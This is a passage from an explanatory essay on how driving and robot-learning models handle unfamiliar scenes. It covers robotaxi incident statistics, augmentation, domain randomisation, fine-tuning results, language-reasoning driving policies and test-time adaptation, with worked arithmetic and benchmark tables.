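Suppose that the human crash rate is set at 1 for every kind of scene, and that a robotaxi's rate in ordinary scenes is 0.05, or 95% lower. Now suppose that in one kind of scene, such as freeway construction zones, the robotaxi crashes 100 times as often as a human driver. If those scenes make up one mile in 10,000, they add only 0.01 to the robotaxi's overall rate, so it still has 94% fewer crashes. A construction worker might have good reason to want the robotaxi off the freeway, even though a passenger would be much safer in it overall.

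Most of the incidents described here don't affect the crash rate, because nobody was hit. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) uses the NTSB's preliminary findings to describe a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026. A student got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The preliminary account doesn't identify any misjudgement by the software. A count of pedestrian injuries would include this crash but none of the illegal bus passes in Austin.

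The lack of collisions at school buses is also weak evidence of safety. Even if each illegal pass had an independent 14% chance of hitting a child, there would be a 5% chance of 20 passes without a collision. The true risk is probably much lower, but 20 passes are too few to show that.

NHTSA thought Waymo's cars had probably passed other school buses before the Atlanta incident, partly because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. In June 2026, CNN counted hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and ignoring emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of its rides were uneventful. Because Waymo provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week, there could be hundreds of incidents even if the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful.

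Robotaxis with the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes, whereas if one human driver misreads a lane closure, the next may read it correctly. Three of Waymo's cars entered the closure near Burlingame. Such errors are correlated, as consecutive missed frames are, so a few difficult scenes can produce many incidents at once. Shared software can also be updated across a whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers. Waymo changed how all its cars behave at school buses in 12 days.

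## Training on more varied scenes and adapting after deployment

When a robotaxi misjudges a construction zone, the obvious remedy is to train it on more construction zones. Developers can also distort existing data, randomise a simulator, generate synthetic scenes, or let the model keep adapting after deployment. Most of these methods raise scores, but it is much less clear how far the gains extend to kinds of variation that the training left out.

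### Distorted images

Data augmentation means altering training examples without changing the right answer. A developer might crop, tilt or recolour a photograph of a bus, keep the label "bus" and train on every version. In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues put each image through several random chains of distortions, blended the results with the original, and penalised the network for giving different answers to different blends. Although they left out distortions that overlapped with those in their test, one network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 26.9% to 11.2%, so augmentation can help with distortions a network has never seen.

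Training on distorted images can also fail to prepare a network for new distortions. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that networks trained on one kind of image noise became better than people at recognizing images with that noise. But training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make them robust to uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people. A plausible explanation is that a network can learn to cancel a single kind of noise, whereas AugMix's blends are too varied to cancel in any one way.

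### Random simulators

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to a whole simulator. Let $\xi$ be a list of the simulator's settings, such as textures, lighting, camera position, friction and the weight of objects. The program draws new settings from a distribution $p(\xi)$ before each run, and training minimises the average loss over all of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_\xi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]$$

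Varying a simulator's settings widely enough during training is meant to make reality look like one more draw from their distribution $p$. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm. Random textures don't predict anything, so the roadside detector that had learned a game engine's single texture would have gained nothing from texture in this training.

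Randomising the physics in a training simulation can matter as much as randomising the images. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another without dropping it. A policy trained with randomised settings reached a median of 13 targets in a row over ten trials on the real hand, compared with a median of zero for a policy trained without them.

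The method works best when the real settings fall inside the random ranges, which is harder to ensure as more settings are randomized. If each of ten ranges has an independent 95% chance of including the true value, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. The ranges also don't help with effects that the simulator lacks, such as a cable dragging on the arm. Still, a policy can sometimes handle conditions outside its training. In a 2019 follow-up, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in simulations whose ranges widened automatically as the policy improved. The training didn't include a rubber glove or fingers tied together, yet the real hand could still make most of the moves while wearing a glove or with two fingers tied, though it did worse than usual. The policy had a memory, and OpenAI found signs that it used this to adjust to the physics during a run. A policy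 without memory has to choose a single action that works on both slippery and rough surfaces, which tends to make its actions cautious.

### Thousands of game levels

Researchers can use video games to measure how much variety is enough, because a program can generate as many levels as they want. They train an agent on a fixed number of levels, test it on new ones from the same program, and compare its scores on the two sets.

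Agents need a surprisingly large number of training levels to do well on new ones. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced CoinRun, agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some gap between training and new levels remained even at 16,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) then built Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before their scores on new levels matched their scores on training levels. In many of the games, training on more levels also raised the score on the training levels themselves, presumably because what an agent learned on one level helped it on the others.

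An agent may process hundreds of millions of frames during such training, but frames from one level have the same layout, so the number of independent examples is closer to the number of levels than to the number of frames. Similarly, a thousand hours of driving on one commuter route are closer to one level than to a thousand.

Generalisation is also easier in these experiments than on a road, because the training and test levels come from the same generator. Training on more levels can't teach an agent to tell apart two cues that the generator always puts together. The CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin had trained on ten times as many levels as the most demanding Procgen games required.

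### Fine-tuning on perturbed robot tasks

LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that varies seven aspects of a robot arm's tasks, also has a training set of perturbed tasks. A developer can test a policy both after ordinary LIBERO training (a zero-shot test) and after fine-tuning on perturbed examples. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports both results for the same model, a VLA in which one component chooses a rough direction of movement and another works out the exact motion.

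| Variation | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 68.9% | 94.5% | +25.6 |
| Image noise | 86.3% | 93.7% | +7.4 |
| Background | 93.4% | 94.3% | +0.9 |
| Object layout | 77.5% | 75.3% | −2.2 |
| Lighting | 97.9% | 95.3% | −2.6 |
| Robot's starting pose | 48.8% | 41.8% | −7.0 |
| Reworded instruction | 92.7% | 83.2% | −9.5 |
| Overall | 79.5% | 82.3% | +2.8 |

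The overall gain of 2.8 points combines a large improvement with several losses. Fine-tuning nearly solved the camera problem, which had affected every model in the earlier comparison, but it made the model worse at following reworded instructions and at starting from a new pose. LIBERO-Plus has more than a thousand variants per category on average, so chance variation in the test can't explain a change of 9.5 points, although a second training run might have produced a different result.

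Wei and colleagues also list results for OpenVLA-OFT with and without fine-tuning on the perturbed tasks. With fine-tuning, its success rate rose from 56.4% to 92.8% with moved cameras but fell slightly, from 31.9% to 30.3%, with new starting poses. Its success rate with reworded instructions rose from 79.5% to 85.8%, so training on more varied scenes doesn't always cause the loss seen in Libra-VLA.

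It is unclear why both models still perform poorly from new starting poses after fine-tuning. The perturbed demonstrations may contain too few of the new movements these poses require, whereas a moved camera changes only the policy's input images. The limit isn't fundamental, since ΔWAM performed well from new starting poses.

The training and test sets come from the same benchmark, so the fine-tuned scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle an eighth kind of variation, such as a wobbling table or a worn gripper. A more informative experiment would leave moved cameras out of the fine-tuning data and then test on them. The losses in the table are a reason for caution, because they show that training on some variations can weaken a model on others.

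### Missing camera views for rare driving scenes

Developers can't train a driving policy on perturbed versions of an event they never recorded. Dashboard cameras often record animals on the road and unusual roadworks, but a policy that takes input from several cameras can't be trained directly on video from one. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a video generator to add the missing camera views to footage of real rare events.

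Their software first estimates the car's path from the front-camera video and smooths out the jitter. It then works out which way each missing camera would have pointed and projects what the front camera saw into that view. For a rear camera, it uses earlier front-camera frames, because the car has since driven past the things they show. A generator fills in the rest one view at a time, conditioning each view on neighbouring ones so that the edges match.

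The generator makes up the rest. If a driver slowed down for a cyclist approaching from the left, outside the front camera's view, the generator may draw an empty side street. The policy then learns to slow down for no visible reason, as it would when imitating an expert who had information it lacks.

To test whether the generated views help, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving VLA that takes four camera views. The front view was real, the telephoto view was cropped from it, and the generator supplied the two side views. They then tested the fine-tuned model in closed loop on rare events in AlpaSim, whose score runs from 0 to 1.

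| Data added to Alpamayo R1 | AlpaSim score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| … and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| … and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
| … and generated views for Waymo recordings too | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Most of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise came from further training on ordinary data. The 10,000 randomly chosen recordings account for 0.182 of the gain, or about 85%, and the rare events with generated views added only 0.032. This smaller gain was concentrated at complex junctions, where the score rose from 0.659 to 0.747. The scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones were all slightly lower than after the random recordings alone.

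The collision rates are based on few events. The paper reports 53 test events, each run twice, but the fine-tuned models' rates of 5.6% and 11.1% match one and two events out of 18. If the rates are based on 18 events, the fall from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two events. The comparison between real and generated side views is more useful. The scores of 0.764 and 0.748 are close, which suggests that generated views can substitute for real ones in this setting, although a test this small could miss a moderate difference.

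The gain depends closely on what the added data contain. Adding the Waymo recordings raised the score for unusual vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 and for cyclists from 0.662 to 0.689, but lowered it at complex junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues counted 671 scenes in the NVIDIA data in which cones or closures overrode the lane markings, compared with 52 in the Waymo data, and 62 in which a worker or police officer directed traffic, compared with none. The Waymo recordings of other difficult driving did not make up for the missing examples.

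### Driving models that reason in words

A policy that could infer what to do from general knowledge might not need an example of every rare scene. Vision-language models have learned from the web that a police officer's gesture can override a traffic light, and several groups have tried to use such knowledge in driving by having the model describe the situation before it acts.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits driving between two models. The first takes the camera image, describes the positions and movements of nearby road users, and writes a short instruction covering both what to do and how to do it, for example to slow down sharply while moving slightly to the right. The second turns this instruction and the image into a path. Most driving data lack such instructions, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write them from simple descriptions of recorded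 drives and the car's actual speed and heading.

SteerVLA's driving score on Bench2Drive was 90.71, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, whose training data it shares. Splitting the work between two models accounted for 2.87 points of the gain, and richer descriptions accounted for the other 1.90. The lead grew to 8.04 points on 11 kinds of scenario the researchers selected as rare, including blocked junctions and accidents. However, these scenarios are rare on real roads and may not be rare in the training data, which come from the same simulator as the benchmark. They are therefore a better test of whether a policy can handle complicated situations than of whether it can handle unfamiliar ones.

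The model also took 2.51 seconds to respond. It ran 20 times per simulated second, which is possible only if the simulator pauses for each answer. On a real road, a car moving at 15 m/s would cover 38 m before the instruction took effect.

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often SimLingo drives better when it writes a description before choosing its path than when it chooses the path directly. They ran it both ways, several times on each Bench2Drive route. Writing the description first improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

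BLUE therefore leaves SimLingo unchanged and adds a small network, called a gate, that decides at every frame whether SimLingo should write. The gate takes as input SimLingo's internal activity just before the model would begin writing. To train the gate, the researchers used about 400 other routes and labeled the stretches where writing had clearly raised the success rate.

With the gate, SimLingo wrote on about 21% of frames and succeeded on 76.2% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 66.9% when it nearly always wrote and 69.6% when it never did. Simpler rules, such as writing only at certain speeds or on complicated routes, reached at most about 72%. A gate trained for a different driving model reached 71.6%, so how useful writing is seems to depend on the model as well as the scene. The gate also cut the average response time from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds. But it doesn't shorten the response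 time when the model writes, so the car still reacts slowest in the scenes where the gate predicts writing is most useful.

Ling and colleagues then tested BLUE on Fail2Drive, which pairs familiar routes with versions that contain something new. Adding BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate on the new versions from 55.0% to 59.0%, or 12 more successes in 300 runs, and on the familiar ones from 79.3% to 84.0%. The gate's benefit thus mostly carried over to scenes unlike those it had trained on, which is encouraging given how few routes it had trained on. But although BLUE improved SimLingo's driving overall, it did not narrow the gap between familiar and new scenes, which went from 24.3 points to 25.0.

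Other policies' success rates fell less on the new routes. BevAD, which uses six cameras and no language labels, succeeded on 83.3% of the familiar routes and 68.7% of the new ones. It had done worse than BLUE on Bench2Drive (72.7%), so the ranking on standard scenarios again didn't predict the ranking on unfamiliar ones. BridgeDrive, which also has LiDAR, succeeded on 75.0% of the new routes. These results show that a policy can do better than BLUE on Fail2Drive's new routes without language, but they can't establish that language is useless, because the policies also differ in sensors and design.

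### Learning from unlabelled images in use

All the methods so far finish their work before the model meets a new scene. Test-time adaptation changes the model, or the way it combines its outputs, while it is in use. Nobody supplies labels at that point, so the model needs some other signal to learn from, and the usual one is its own confidence. For predicted probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the entropy is

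$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy minimisation adjusts some of the model's parameters $\phi$ by a small step that makes the prediction more confident:

$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\eta\,\nabla_\phi H(p)$$

The rationale is that confident predictions are usually right. If all of a model's predictions in fog have low confidence, it may be processing the image badly, and settings that restore its confidence may also restore its accuracy.

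The formula does not use the correct label, however. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the score $z_k$ is $-p_k(\log p_k+H)$, which is always negative for the leading class unless all the probabilities are equal. A gradient descent step therefore raises the leading class's score, even if that class is wrong. Suppose a model given an image of a pedestrian in falling snow assigns 60% to "post", 30% to "pedestrian" and 10% to "cyclist". One step of size 1 applied directly to the scores changes these to about 68%, 24% and 8%, making the model more confident in the wrong answer. In practice the step changes parameters that the model uses for every image, so it may also make the model more likely to mistake the next snow-covered pedestrian for a post.

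### What a controlled comparison found

There are dozens of methods for adapting CLIP, a model that compares images with written descriptions. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 20 of them in the same software for *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). Average entropy and accuracy over a batch of images had a correlation of −0.93, so batches with more confident predictions tended to be more accurate.

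The table gives average accuracy on three groups of tests. The first consists of four altered versions of ImageNet, including the remade test set described earlier. The second covers specialised subjects such as aircraft types, and the third is ImageNet-C, which contains blurred and noisy pictures.

| Method | Altered ImageNets | Specialised subjects | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
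| TPS | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

Each method did best on a different kind of shift. TPS makes small changes to the stored representation of each class, OnZeta keeps a running estimate of how common each class is, and DeYO adjusts the layers that rescale the network's internal signals, which noise and blur disturb directly. To choose among them, a developer would have to know which kind of shift to expect. A wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy, since two of the other methods lowered it to about 4% on corrupted images.

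Even the best results recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the shift. CLIP's accuracy is 66.7% on the original ImageNet and about 41 points lower on the corrupted images. DeYO regained fewer than ten of those points. TPS raised accuracy on the remade ImageNet from 60.9% to 64.0%, but it raised accuracy on the original slightly more, from 66.7% to 70.3%, so the gap remained, as it did with BLUE.

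Much of the gain came from using many copies of each image rather than from changing the model. TPT makes cropped and distorted copies, keeps the ones on which CLIP is most confident, and takes one optimization step to lower the entropy of their average prediction. Raising the number of steps from 1 to 20 improved accuracy by about four points but took 15 times as long. Using more copies with a single step improved accuracy nearly as much. ZERO, which leaves the model unchanged and takes a majority vote over the predictions for the confident copies, averaged 60.9% on the altered ImageNets, compared with 59.9% for TPT.

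TPT normally returns the model to its original state after each image. When Huang and colleagues let the changes accumulate instead, the model did well on the first 500 images, but its accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at about 3%. They attribute the collapse to early errors that later updates reinforced. A system processing ten images a second would reach 2,000 images in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Frequent resets prevent the collapse, but they also discard what the model has learned about current conditions, such as fog.

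### Why video is harder than shuffled photographs

Most adaptation tests show a model its images in random order. A batch of 64 then contains many different objects, and errors on some partly cancel errors on others. Consecutive frames from a car show almost the same thing. If the errors in any two of $n$ frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the frames contain about as much independent information as

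$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

separate images. With $\rho=0.9$, 64 frames are worth about 1.1. A model that updates on them is in effect taking 64 steps on one picture, and if it has misread that picture, every step goes the wrong way.

Some classes also appear far more often than others in a car's video. Methods that track how often each class appears can overfit to the last few minutes. After ten minutes on an empty motorway, such a method may treat pedestrians as very rare, which makes it more likely to miss them when the car exits into a town and the label distribution shifts again.

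Huang and colleagues tested this second problem by arranging images so that the same classes came in runs. The CLIP methods mostly avoided the collapse common among older adaptation methods, but their accuracy stayed close to that of unadapted CLIP and fell as the runs grew longer. Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, improved with longer runs because they label a batch jointly and can use the fact that neighbouring images often share a class. In the extreme case, with one class at a time, MOON reached 71.0% and StatA 53.5%.

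The same assumption could be dangerous in a car, where the most important object may be the one that differs from those just before it. The test also used separate photographs, so it reproduced the lopsided mix of classes found in real video but not the near-identical frames. Adaptation speed matters in video too, because a car at 15 m/s travels about 5 m in the 0.35 seconds TPT took per image.

### Variations that nobody generated

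Once a model has trained on a variation, testing it on that variation no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar ones. This happened to ImageNet-C, and it happens to LIBERO-Plus when a policy is fine-tuned on its perturbed tasks. DAgger and recovery data have a similar limit because they cover only some of the mistakes a policy can make.

For recorded events, there is at least a way to estimate how much remains unseen. Suppose a fleet has logged $n$ unusual events, and $n_1$ of them are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the probability that the next unusual event will be of an entirely new kind at roughly

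$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

If 600 of 10,000 logged events were each the only one of their kind, about 6% of future events would be of a kind not yet logged. This estimate is based on events recorded on the road, but it depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds and assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same places.

Generated variations can't support such an estimate, because people chose which kinds of variation to include. LIBERO-Plus has seven kinds, each with many examples, so $n_1$ is zero and the formula would put the chance of meeting an eighth at zero, even though real kitchens almost certainly vary in other ways.

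Developers can better estimate how a policy will perform in new scenes by keeping an entire kind of variation out of training and testing on it once. Fail2Drive's new situations served this purpose for policies trained before its release. Each time developers revise a policy to fix the failures they found, someone has to devise a new kind of variation for the next test.
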